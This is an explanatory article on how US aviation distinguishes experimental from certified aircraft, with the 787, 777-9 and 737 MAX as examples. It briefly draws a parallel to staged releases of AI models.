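# Experimental and certified status in aviation as a model for AI releases

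## What do "experimental" and "certified" mean for an aircraft?

In the United States, a civil aircraft generally may not fly without an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These certificates come in two classes, standard and special. Airliners fly on a standard certificate, which depends on a type certificate, the FAA's finding that the design meets the applicable safety rules. Aircraft with a narrower approval, or with none, fly on a special certificate. The best-known special certificate is the experimental one, which lets a manufacturer fly a prototype for stated purposes and within set limits before anyone has shown that the design meets those rules.

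The Boeing 787 has been both experimental and certified. Two Boeing pilots first flew it on 15 December 2009, beginning a test programme that Australian Aviation's *Boeing 787 flies* (2009) described as 3,100 hours with six aircraft. The following April, the third airplane flew four times in one day to simulate airline service. Its radio call sign that day was "Boeing 003 Heavy Experimental", according to World Airline News' *Boeing tests 787-8 N787BX in simulated airline service* (2010). The FAA granted the type certificate on 26 August 2011, and the Japanese airline All Nippon Airways began passenger service two months later. The 787 has since carried more than one billion passengers, according to Boeing's *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead* (2026).

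One of the test airplanes, ZA004, never changed status along with the rest. Boeing's *Last 787-8 test airplane bows out after years of breakthroughs* (2026) records that it joined the test programme in February 2010 and made more than 670 test flights before Boeing retired it sixteen years later. MyPlane.com's copy of the FAA registry entry, *N7874*, still classes it as experimental, for research and for showing compliance with the rules. The entry gives an airworthiness date of April 2025, when other 787s had been carrying passengers for more than thirteen years. ZA004 spent 2025 helping to certify a new engine variant, and an airplane fitted with parts not yet approved does not match the approved design, even if the rest of it is well proven.

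The first Boeing 777 went the other way, from test aircraft to airliner. Boeing tested it, stripped it for parts and left it in the factory until Cathay Pacific, short of aircraft in 2000, asked for it to be rebuilt. Cathay Pacific's *The very first Boeing 777 retires* reports more than 20,000 flights over the next 18 years. So "experimental" describes a particular airframe in a given condition and use, and you can tell little about its status from the model name.

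### Four things that can be "certified"

Calling an airplane "certified" can mean any of four legally distinct things. Three of them appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44704*.

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design. The head of the FAA "shall issue" one on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. Read literally, this means the FAA must certify any design that passes. The FAA decides whether a design passes after a long process of plans, analyses and flight tests.

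A production certificate covers the factory. The FAA issues it when it finds that the aircraft built there will conform to the type certificate. *How it Works* (2026), a short FAA guide to the process, calls the type certificate a design approval and the production certificate a manufacturing approval.

The airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, and the aircraft's registered owner applies for it. Before issuing it, the FAA must find under the statute that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. An aircraft built badly from an approved design should therefore be denied a certificate. A manufacturer with a production certificate that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft for its first airworthiness certificate faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft.

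A company that wants to run an airline also needs an air carrier operating certificate, which covers the company and how it operates, so owning a 787 in perfect condition is not enough.

A passenger on a US airline's 787 depends on all four. In 2010 the 787 test airplanes had only one, an experimental airworthiness certificate. Their flights were lawful because section 44711 of the same title of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions and exemption*, bans operating a civil aircraft "without an airworthiness certificate in effect", and an experimental certificate is an airworthiness certificate. People often call such an aircraft "uncertified", which is a little misleading because it lacks the finding about its design but still needs the regulator's permission to fly.

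The ban also covers operating an aircraft "in violation of a term of the certificate". The FAA can therefore write limits into an experimental certificate, and a pilot who ignores them is in the same legal position as one who flies without a certificate. A parallel clause forbids anyone to operate as an air carrier without an operating certificate or in breach of its terms. The airworthiness clause applies to operating an aircraft, so a person can build an untried airplane without an airworthiness certificate but needs one to fly it.

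### The categories between prototype and airliner

The FAA issues several kinds of airworthiness certificate besides standard and experimental. The table uses the classes in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the online text of the FAA's rules as of July 2026. Some of the purposes come from the FAA's plain-language guide, *Special Airworthiness Certificates*. Everything below the first row is a special certificate.

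| Category | What it is for | What the approval rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General use, including airline service | A type certificate, and a finding that the aircraft conforms to it |
| Primary | Pleasure and personal flying in simple aircraft | A type certificate in the primary category |
| Restricted | Special jobs such as crop spraying, aerial surveying and pipeline patrol | A type certificate limited to those jobs |
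| Limited | Civilian flying of surplus military aircraft | A limited type certificate and an inspection |
| Provisional | Special operations of a design with temporary approval | A provisional type certificate, good for 12 or 24 months |
| Light-sport | Personal travel, flight training and some aerial work in light-sport aircraft | The manufacturer's statement that the aircraft meets an industry consensus standard, plus an FAA inspection |
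| Experimental | Research, compliance tests, crew training, exhibition, racing, market surveys, and flying home-built or kit-built aircraft | A stated purpose and operating limits, with no need for a type certificate |
| Special flight permit | Particular flights, such as a trip to a repair base, by an aircraft that may not currently meet the rules | A judgement that the aircraft is capable of safe flight |

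The rows are ordered only roughly from more evidence to less. For example, a crop sprayer and a retired fighter have both passed some examination of their design, and it is hard to say which examination was stricter. The sharpest change is at the light-sport row, where the manufacturer declares that its own design meets the standard. The FAA inspects the aircraft but issues no type certificate.

"Experimental" covers two groups of aircraft. The first is prototypes and test airplanes like ZA004. Their certificates, issued for research, compliance testing, crew training or market surveys, last at most three years unless the FAA renews them. The second is mostly aircraft that hobbyists built for their own education or recreation, along with racers and display aircraft. Their certificates have no time limit unless the FAA finds good cause to set one. Manufacturers use experimental status as a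 stage on the way to a type certificate, while a home builder may never apply for anything else. Anyone who borrows the category for another technology has to decide which group to copy, because an operator who can keep experimental status permanently has no reason to go on to certification.

The FAA also changes these categories over time. Its *Mosaic NPRM* (2023), a notice of proposed rules, included changes to the duration, permitted purposes and operating limits of experimental certificates, and wider uses for light-sport aircraft. The FAA last amended the classes in the table in July 2025.

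Europe has fewer categories than the United States for aircraft that cannot hold a normal certificate of airworthiness. Such an aircraft may get a permit to fly, which *Permit to fly*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines as an individual airworthiness certificate that depends on approved flight conditions. EASA's *When do I need a Permit to Fly* explains that the permit covers both aircraft that fail to meet the requirements and aircraft that have not yet been shown to meet them. The purposes listed in *Permit to Fly*, from Croatia's aviation authority (CCAA), include development, showing compliance, crew training and market surveys, which are experimental purposes in the United States. They also include delivery flights and testing newly built aircraft, for which an American owner would get a special flight permit.

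### Fewer proofs for fewer people

The regulator accepts less proof of safety in return for fewer people being exposed to the danger. This is an inference from how the rules fit together. The FAA's certificate rules come closest to stating it where they require applicants for experimental certificates to supply any information the FAA finds necessary "to safeguard the general public".

The trade is clearest where exposure rises in steps. A manufacturer must normally fly an untried airplane for at least 50 hours before using it for sales demonstrations or to train a customer's crews. An owner who converts an aircraft from restricted work to carrying passengers for compensation or hire (payment or other benefit) must have it inspected each time, unless the FAA finds that unnecessary. The aircraft may be identical apart from a spray tank, but it now carries passengers.

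Boeing followed the same logic in its own test programme. In January 2010, after 15 flights and nearly 60 hours in the air, it announced that the 787 had finished its initial airworthiness testing, so more crew members could now take part in flights (Boeing, 2010).

The FAA can also reduce people's exposure to a certified design when new evidence weakens the proof that it is safe. The Boeing 787 had held a type certificate for well over a year when the FAA grounded it in January 2013 after battery failures, including one that forced an All Nippon Airways flight to make an emergency landing. Customers already had fifty of the jets. The following month, Boeing got permission for test flights under a special airworthiness certificate. AIN's *FAA Clears Boeing For 787 Test Flights* (2013), a trade-press report, lists the conditions: inspect the batteries and cables before each flight, watch the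 flight computer for battery messages throughout, and land at once if one appears. Business Insider reported that the flights would also stay in defined airspace over unpopulated areas.

Counting the people at risk is too crude a measure of exposure, because they differ in how much they know about the risk and whether they agreed to it. The crew of a test airplane know that it is unproven, have trained for it, and can refuse to fly. Passengers have chosen to fly, but they cannot judge the airplane for themselves and rely on the certificates. The uninvolved public, meaning people who could be harmed by a machine they neither operate nor chose to use, have not agreed to the risk, and most of them will not know that a test is under way overhead.

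Crew, passengers and people on the ground each need a different kind of protection. Keeping the crew small limits how many of them can die in one accident, and barring passengers keeps them out of danger, but neither measure protects people living under the flight path. Restricting where the aircraft flies does protect them, which is why the 2013 flights kept to empty country and why an applicant for a research certificate has to tell the FAA the areas over which the experiment will take place. Such restrictions are fairly easy to arrange in aviation because an aircraft is in one place at a time and a regulator can mark the permitted area on a map.

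The rules do not always limit public exposure to aircraft with little proof of safety. Exhibition and air racing are both recognised experimental purposes, and both put such aircraft in front of crowds. Spectators have chosen to attend, so they fall somewhere between passengers and the uninvolved public. But a regulator that cared only about exposure would be unlikely to include air shows among the permitted purposes, so the FAA evidently gives some weight to the benefits of a flight as well.

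### The comparison with AI models

AI developers also widen access to a new system in stages. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model for its own work, whether or not outsiders also have access. A limited release gives access to selected outside users, often under a label such as "preview" or "experimental". In a general release, the developer opens the model to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms, or publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules, that limit harmful use or behaviour of a model. In the aviation sense, "experimental" and "certified" would be legal statuses for a model, and no known law yet creates them.

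In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models, "like airplanes, should be required to go through technical testing and auditing", and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of those that fall short. These rules would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Amodei thought the analogy was sound for the present stage, but that later systems might be less like airplanes than like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon. His passage on regulation draws on certification in aviation law, the test that a product must pass before release. It does not discuss the experimental certificate, under which the 787 flew for its first twenty months.

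## How does a new aircraft design earn a type certificate?

A manufacturer first agrees with the regulator on which rules its design must meet and what will count as proof, then spends years producing that proof. The FAA divides the work into seven phases, from a briefing on the proposed aircraft to a production certificate for the factory.

### From application to certificate

After a company applies, the FAA convenes a board and sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules and special conditions the design must meet. For a large airliner, most of the list comes from the version of Part 25 of the FAA's regulations in force on the date of the application. This keeps the requirements stable while the company develops the aircraft, but it also means a new airliner can enter service under rules that are several years old.

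When no existing rule fits a new feature, Section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the FAA to prescribe special conditions for the "novel or unusual" feature. These must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. For example, Boeing's 777-9 has wingtips that fold upwards so that it can fit at existing airport gates, but a takeoff with the tips folded could be disastrous. In 2018 the FAA issued special conditions that required, among other things, more than one warning to the crew and a means of preventing such a takeoff. A company can also ask for an exemption, or show that something else in the design makes up for not following a rule exactly. The FAA records these negotiations in documents called issue papers.

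Next, the company drafts certification plans, which set out how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA staff check that each method is technically sound and settle the acceptance criteria, so the two sides debate the method before either knows the result.

Much of the proof comes from tests on the ground. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect it to meet in service. In 2019 Boeing bent the wings of a 777-9 test airframe upwards until the fuselage split at about 99 per cent of the required load, the Seattle Times reported.

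eCFR's *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests* requires the company to carry out every test needed to determine compliance. Before it presents an aircraft to the FAA, the company must normally show that the materials, parts and manufacturing processes match the design on paper. It may not change the aircraft between showing this and presenting it, so FAA pilots test the design that the paperwork describes. The FAA then issues a type inspection authorization, and its pilots and engineers can join the official test flights.

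Until the design earns its type certificate, all these aircraft fly on experimental certificates, which the FAA issues under eCFR's *§ 21.191 Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* for research and for showing compliance with regulations.

The flight-test rule, section 21.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), also requires a company to suspend its tests if its own test pilot is unable or unwilling to make one of them, or if the company finds a fault that would make further flying unduly hazardous or further data meaningless. The company may resume only after showing that it has corrected the problem.

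Function and reliability flying comes late in the programme and resembles ordinary service. An aircraft with a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before must fly at least 300 hours, and any other aircraft that the requirement covers must fly at least 150. The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same two figures for Britain. The flying is meant to give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft is reliable and works properly. In a training quiz from ARSA (2025), a trade association for repair stations, the wrong answer was that the tests must establish "technical certainty".

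A final board then reviews the findings, and the FAA issues the type certificate. The production certificate, which usually comes at about the same time, depends on a separate audit of the factory and its quality controls.

### The one-in-a-billion target

The 300 hours of function and reliability flying, roughly a month's use for a long-haul airliner, are unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in a million hours. An airliner's most dangerous faults have to be far rarer than that. The FAA's advisory circular 25.1309-1B, issued in 2024, bases the acceptable probability of a system failure on how severe its consequences would be.

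| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, or distress and possible injuries on board | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people on board | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

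The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per ten million flight hours for all systems combined. They then assumed, without counting them, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them.

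No manufacturer could fly enough test hours to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about three in *n* hours. Confirming a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure. A test fleet that flies 5,000 hours without a failure can show only that the rate is below roughly one in 1,700 hours.

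Engineers use failure analysis and redundancy to meet the target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They begin with a catastrophe, such as loss of all flight controls, and work back to every combination of failures that could cause it. They then assign each part a failure rate from tests and past service. Suppose two flight computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours on average. The chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. On a ten-hour flight it is one in 100 million, or one in a billion per hour, which only just meets the target.

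This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one failure in a hundred disables both computers at once, through a shared software error or a flooded equipment bay, the pair fails about once in ten million hours, a hundred times more often than allowed. The FAA therefore also forbids any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

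Certification also depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries were a novel feature, for which the FAA wrote special conditions in 2007. Boeing calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In February 2013, the head of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, pointed out that this had happened twice in fewer than 100,000 flight hours. The gap between estimate and experience matters for any product, including AI models, whose makers lack a long record of component failures.

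### The Boeing 777-9

Boeing first flew the 777-9, a larger 777 with a new wing and engines, in January 2020. It is seeking to certify the airplane through an amendment to the original 777's type certificate. The FAA approved the engine, GE Aerospace's GE9X, in September 2020, but did not authorise the airplane's first official flight tests until July 2024. By May 2026 the test fleet had flown more than 4,700 hours, according to *Uspješan test iznad SAD*, a report in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz. Military Aerospace's *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service* reports that the FAA opened a further phase of official testing soon afterwards and that Boeing expected a certificate by the end of the year.

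Concerns about the durability of an engine seal disrupted that plan. GE had disclosed in February that it was studying the seal, more than five years after the engine passed certification with about 5,000 hours of testing. It redesigned the part and began shipping engines with the new version in August. Boeing still needed to fly its ETOPS tests, which a twin-engine airliner must pass before flying routes more than an hour from the nearest suitable airport. CAPA's *GE Aerospace expecting FAA certification for engines with upgraded mid-seal* (2026) reported that the FAA would not allow the test flights until there was a complete plan for certifying the seal.

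In October the FAA told the trade publication FlightGlobal that it would not certify the airplane until it had approved the new seal. The Russian site iXBT Live's *В США сертификация лайнеров Boeing 777-9 будет зависеть от одобрения авиадвигателей GE9X* (2026) relayed the statement and added that Boeing may fly the ETOPS tests with the old seal fitted. A known defect can therefore be acceptable on an experimental aircraft with a test crew but still prevent certification.

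In late November 2026, nearly seven years after its first flight, the Boeing 777-9 still had no approval for passenger service. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026) described certification as "heading for yet another delay", although CAPA's *Singapore Airlines confirms 777-9 delivery schedule remains unchanged* (2026) reported that the airline still expected its first 777-9 in 2027. Boeing has sold more than 620 aircraft of the 777X family, and it took a $4.9 billion charge on the programme in a single quarter of 2025, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Won't Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says* (2026). Despite this commercial pressure, the 777-9 cannot enter passenger service until it is certified.

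### The dispute over electric air taxis

Boeing knows which rules apply to a large jet, but companies developing electric air taxis have had to negotiate the rules as well as meet them. These aircraft take off vertically like a helicopter and cruise on wings like an airplane. In December 2025 Troy Nehls, who chairs the House aviation subcommittee, complained that none of the companies had a type-certified aircraft yet.

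According to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), the FAA has separate standards for small airplanes, large airplanes and helicopters. For an aircraft that fits none of them, it can use an issue paper to assemble a certification basis from parts of several. The company and the FAA exchange drafts and reliability data until they agree. This exchange is the slowest part of the process. Industry executives told Nehls's subcommittee that they could not tell which standards would apply or how the FAA made its decisions.

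A bill introduced in the Senate in February 2026, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, is meant to make this more predictable. The FAA would have 180 days to publish a plan that includes a stable policy on the subjects that issue papers commonly cover. Within 270 days it would have to give expected time ranges for the main milestones. It would also have to specify which routine findings a company's staff could make on the FAA's behalf. The Senate commerce committee approved an amended version on 22 July with three votes against, and by early August the companion bill in the House had not left committee.

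The companies' stronger complaint is that the rules are unclear, since years spent finding out which standard applies do not make an aircraft any safer. The time needed to gather safety evidence is harder to object to, because these designs have no service history. The bill largely allows for that time. The Senate committee labelled the timelines "non-binding", and the FAA could exclude complex issues from them altogether. A binding deadline could force the FAA to decide on an aircraft before its maker had finished proving it safe.

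### What follows the certificate

The company that holds a type certificate must keep looking for faults and report serious failures and defects to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of confirming them. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft. If the design has to change, eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* requires the company to submit a correction when the FAA asks for one, and to give the approved details to every operator.

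AVweb's *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* describes a typical directive from November 2026, when the 787's design had held its certificate for fifteen years. Boeing had no records to confirm that it had inspected the fuel tank sealant in some 787s, and the FAA warned that a lightning strike could cause an explosion. Owners of 60 US-registered aircraft must test the sealant and repair it where necessary. The FAA expects the tests to take 34 hours of work and cost $2,890 per airplane, before any repairs.

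A manufacturer can also amend its type certificate to improve a certified design. A company that wants to alter someone else's design, for instance to turn passenger jets into freighters, can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again, eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the company to apply for a new certificate.

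Most design changes do not require a new type certificate, and section 21.101 determines which rules they must meet. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force when the company applies to make it. The company may use older rules in three main cases: the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the change does not affect the part in question, or meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA must treat a change as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or undermines the assumptions behind the original certificate. It must also consider earlier changes together with the new one, which makes it harder for a company to avoid newer rules by splitting a major redesign into small steps.

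The FAA adopted this approach in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. Manufacturers have an incentive to build derivatives because they have less to prove, and because airlines can save money if their pilots need little retraining.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing derived the 737 MAX from an airliner that the FAA had certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push its nose up further when the nose was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail to push the nose down, so that the airplane would handle like earlier 737s. Boeing wanted pilots of those older models to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

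Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the tail from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the airplane and the oncoming air, and could activate repeatedly if that sensor was wrong. Boeing's analysts rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. That rating meant the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply.

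Boeing employees did much of the checking. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate findings to qualified people outside the agency, and since 2009 the FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to make many of them. The practical case is strong, since the FAA could hardly employ a specialist in every system of every aircraft. But the people in such a unit act for the FAA while being paid by a manufacturer that benefits from quick approval. In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators later published, 39 per cent of the authorised staff who responded reported potential undue pressure.

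The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed also did not know that MCAS now worked at low speed, and they agreed to leave it out of the manuals. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an airworthiness directive instructing crews how to counter the movement of the tail, and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a correction, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines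 MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other regulators.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training.

The certification rules could have caught this fault. If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, the rule on single failures would have barred it from relying on one sensor. The error was an assumption about how quickly frightened pilots would react to several alarms at once, which Boeing had not tested realistically and the FAA had not examined closely enough.

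Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions closely match the problems in the MAX case. The U.S. Code now requires an airliner manufacturer to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. The manufacturer must do this even where the FAA has delegated the checking. It must also disclose later design changes that materially affect what it has told the FAA, and describe the system in the flight manual. Each knowing violation can cost the company up to $1 million, which is small compared with the price of an airliner. An airline pilot who knowingly makes a false statement on these matters for a manufacturer loses their licence.

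The act kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit. It must also itself review the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. The 737 MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026 after more than 2,000 hours of test flying, was the first airliner to go through the full requirements, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). The aircraft has an improved system for measuring the angle of the airflow, which Boeing plans to add to the rest of the MAX family.

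The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual new airplanes, first for the MAX in 2019 and then for the 787 in 2022. It began sharing that work with Boeing again in September 2025 and restored the company's authority in July 2026, according to AVweb.

Manufacturers would like more delegation. In November 2026 Mark Burns, the president of the business-jet maker Gulfstream, urged the FAA to oversee the high-risk parts of testing and leave routine ones to the companies. AIN's *Gulfstream's Mark Burns Pushes for Evolving Aircraft Certification Process* (2026) reports that he told an industry meeting Gulfstream had practically started over with each of three similar jets, and that the fourth had gone better because the FAA concentrated on the risks. Concentrating on the risks is a sensible use of a regulator's limited staff, provided that the FAA decides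 for itself what counts as high-risk instead of relying on the manufacturer's rating, as it did with Boeing's rating of MCAS.

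## What may an experimental aircraft do, and whom may it carry?

Each experimental certificate names one or more purposes, and flying the aircraft for any other purpose is a violation, even if the flight is safe. For example, a company with a certificate for research may not take a prospective customer up for a sales demonstration unless the certificate also covers market surveys.

Most of the purposes below come from the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*. The last one took effect later that month as part of MOSAIC, a package of rule changes the FAA proposed in 2023.

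| Purpose | What the certificate allows |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Testing new designs, equipment, operating techniques or uses for aircraft |
| Showing compliance | Flight tests for a type certificate or a major design change, including function and reliability flying |
| Crew training | Training the applicant's own flight crews |
| Exhibition | Flying at air shows and for film or television, travelling there and back, and staying in practice |
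| Air racing | Racing, practising, and travelling to and from races |
| Market surveys | Surveys, sales demonstrations and training customers' crews |
| Amateur-built aircraft | Operating an aircraft that hobbyists mostly built themselves |
| Primary kit-built aircraft | Operating a simple aircraft assembled from a certified manufacturer's kit without its supervision |
| Light-sport aircraft | Operating one built from a kit, or one that used to fly in the light-sport category |
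| Former military aircraft | Operating them as civil aircraft, for instance to move one to where it will fly for the government |

For home-built and light-sport aircraft, the purpose is simply "operating" them, so their owners can fly for pleasure. A manufacturer, however, has to connect each flight of a prototype to a test, a demonstration or some other stated activity.

The entry for former light-sport aircraft lets an owner exchange light-sport status for the lower experimental status, which an owner who wants to modify the aircraft may find worthwhile. The owner of a factory-built light-sport airplane needs authorisation from the manufacturer, or from someone acceptable to the FAA, to make a major alteration. FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) lists no such requirement for experimental aircraft. But a light-sport aircraft may do paid aerial work such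 as surveying, while an experimental one may do aerial work only for research and development.

### Limits on every flight

Section 91.319 of the FAA's rules sets operating limits for all experimental aircraft, and the FAA can add more to a particular certificate, including limits on who may be on board. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft having experimental certificates*, as it stood in May 2025, first confines a new aircraft to a flight test area that the FAA assigns. The aircraft may leave only after its operator has shown two things:

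- The pilot can control it throughout its normal range of speeds and in every manoeuvre that it will perform.
- It has no hazardous operating characteristics or design features.

The first condition depends on how the owner plans to use the airplane. An owner who plans only to cruise between small airports does not have to show that the airplane can recover from a loop, but then its pilot may not fly loops in it.

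Other limits apply even outside the test area. The pilot must fly in daylight under visual flight rules unless the FAA authorises something else. In practice, these rules mean staying clear of cloud and watching for other aircraft. The pilot must also avoid densely populated areas and congested airways. The pilot must tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental, and must tell air traffic controllers when using their services.

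The FAA often relaxes these limits for individual aircraft. Many home-built airplanes are allowed to fly at night or in cloud once they have the right instruments. The 2025 text also allowed the FAA to authorise takeoffs and landings over densely populated areas. Since 24 July 2026 it has been able to authorise certain experimental aircraft to fly over such areas in all phases of flight, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*.

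In its MOSAIC rule, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), the FAA says it bases the rigour of certification "on the exposure of the public to risk". The rule's summary rates that exposure as low or very low for experimental aircraft, and as low to medium for small aircraft with type certificates. Experimental aircraft are less proven, but they get the lower rating because operating limits keep most people away from them. If the FAA lets many of them fly over cities, the public's exposure will rise without any new evidence about their designs.

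### Flying for payment

The rule against making money with an experimental aircraft is narrower than the common summary, which is that nobody may do it. The FAA had recently rewritten the rule when Gregory Reigel, an aviation lawyer, summarized it that way in January 2025. He wrote in *Understanding Experimental Aircraft Limitations* (Reigel, 2025) that such an aircraft may not operate for compensation or hire, whether or not it carries persons or property.

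The older wording, in the January edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), banned "carrying persons or property for compensation or hire". It had no exceptions, but it applied only to carrying people or property. A rule that took effect in December 2024 limited the ban to particular kinds of operation. These include any flight that requires an air carrier or commercial operator certificate, such as an airline or charter flight, as well as crop spraying, carrying loads slung beneath helicopters, flights by foreign airlines, and some shared-ownership schemes for business jets.

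The new wording is stricter than it looks because it also refers to section 119.1(e) of the FAA's rules. That section lists commercial flights that do not need an air carrier certificate, including short sightseeing tours, aerial photography and parachute drops. The ban therefore covers most of the ways a stranger might pay for a seat, whether or not the operator would otherwise need a certificate.

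Three FAA legal interpretations show what the agency allows and forbids. They predate the new wording, but the FAA would probably reach much the same results today.

In 2007 a company asked the FAA about its plan to lease a business jet with an experimental certificate, through a chain of contractors, to the Department of Defense for testing military equipment. The company argued that carrying people was only incidental to the tests. The FAA (2008) rejected the argument. An operator could carry its own employees if the flight needed them, since the FAA did not regard that as carriage for hire. But a paid operator that carried the department's employees would break the rule, even if they were on board to run the tests. A manufacturer can therefore fly its own engineers on a prototype, but not a paying customer's engineers, even to do the same work.

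The owner of a home-built airplane wanted to fly a magnetic survey with his own sensors and perhaps sell the data. The FAA (2013) replied that it "does not impose a complete prohibition" on using experimental aircraft for compensation or hire, and that selling the data would not break the ban because he would be carrying only his own equipment. But the FAA's standard limits for home-built aircraft allow them to fly only for recreation and education once testing is over. If his certificate contained that limit, he could fly the survey only for those purposes. He might also need a commercial pilot's licence.

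The third case involved a former military jet trainer with an exhibition certificate. Its operator wanted to charge members of the public to sit at the controls while he filmed them, and to give each a DVD. He called this a "motion picture, television or similar production", which would have fitted the exhibition purpose. The FAA's *Operating Limitations for Experimental Exhibition Aircraft* (2011) describes the arrangement as a violation because it involved carrying a person for payment. Passengers could fly free on practice flights or on the way to an air show, but not during the show unless they were needed for the flight.

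FAA inspectors also told headquarters that operators often presented paying passengers as guests on practice flights, and that this could be hard to disprove. The purpose of a flight can be just as hard to establish. In a 2009 case that the memorandum discusses, a pilot carried someone during a flyover of a parade, which the FAA said was an exhibition. The judge noted that nobody had given evidence that the pilot demonstrated the aircraft's performance or capabilities.

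Flying lessons caused the largest dispute. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld an FAA order against a company that sold lessons in a Second World War fighter. The court reasoned that a student who pays for a lesson is a person carried for compensation. The fighter was in the limited category, which had the same ban on carrying people for compensation as the experimental category, and the FAA applied the court's reasoning to experimental aircraft too. Thousands of owners then needed written permission to pay an instructor to teach them in their own airplanes. This was perverse, because lessons in an unfamiliar aircraft make its pilot safer. Congress told the FAA to change the rule, and the U.S. Department of Transportation says the 2024 rule carries out that instruction.

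Owners can now pay for lessons in their own experimental aircraft without FAA permission. The instructor may not supply the aircraft, and nobody may advertise it for training or profit from its use. Other operators need written FAA permission, called a letter of deviation authority, and must apply at least 60 days in advance with a detailed training programme. Letters issued under the old system expired on 1 December 2026 (AVweb, *Legacy Experimental Aircraft LODAs Expire Today*). The exception covers only the training, testing and checking of pilots, so an operator cannot lawfully use it to sell joyrides.

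Congress has also allowed experimental aircraft to carry people and property for payment on flights that support spaceflight, for example to train future crews. Counsel Stack's *Special rule for certain aircraft operations* reproduces the statute, which MOSAIC added to the operating rules. Exemptions have allowed passengers on other paid flights.

The government has also arranged for aircraft to do useful work before they are certified. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation began three years of trials in 26 states, and Beta Technologies made the first flights with its electric Alia CX300. *DOT's 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin* (Daleo, 2026) reports that these flights demonstrated medical deliveries in Maryland and Virginia. Carrying medical supplies provides practical experience with a new design without endangering passengers, though the crew and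 the people below still face some risk.

### From a kit to the first passenger

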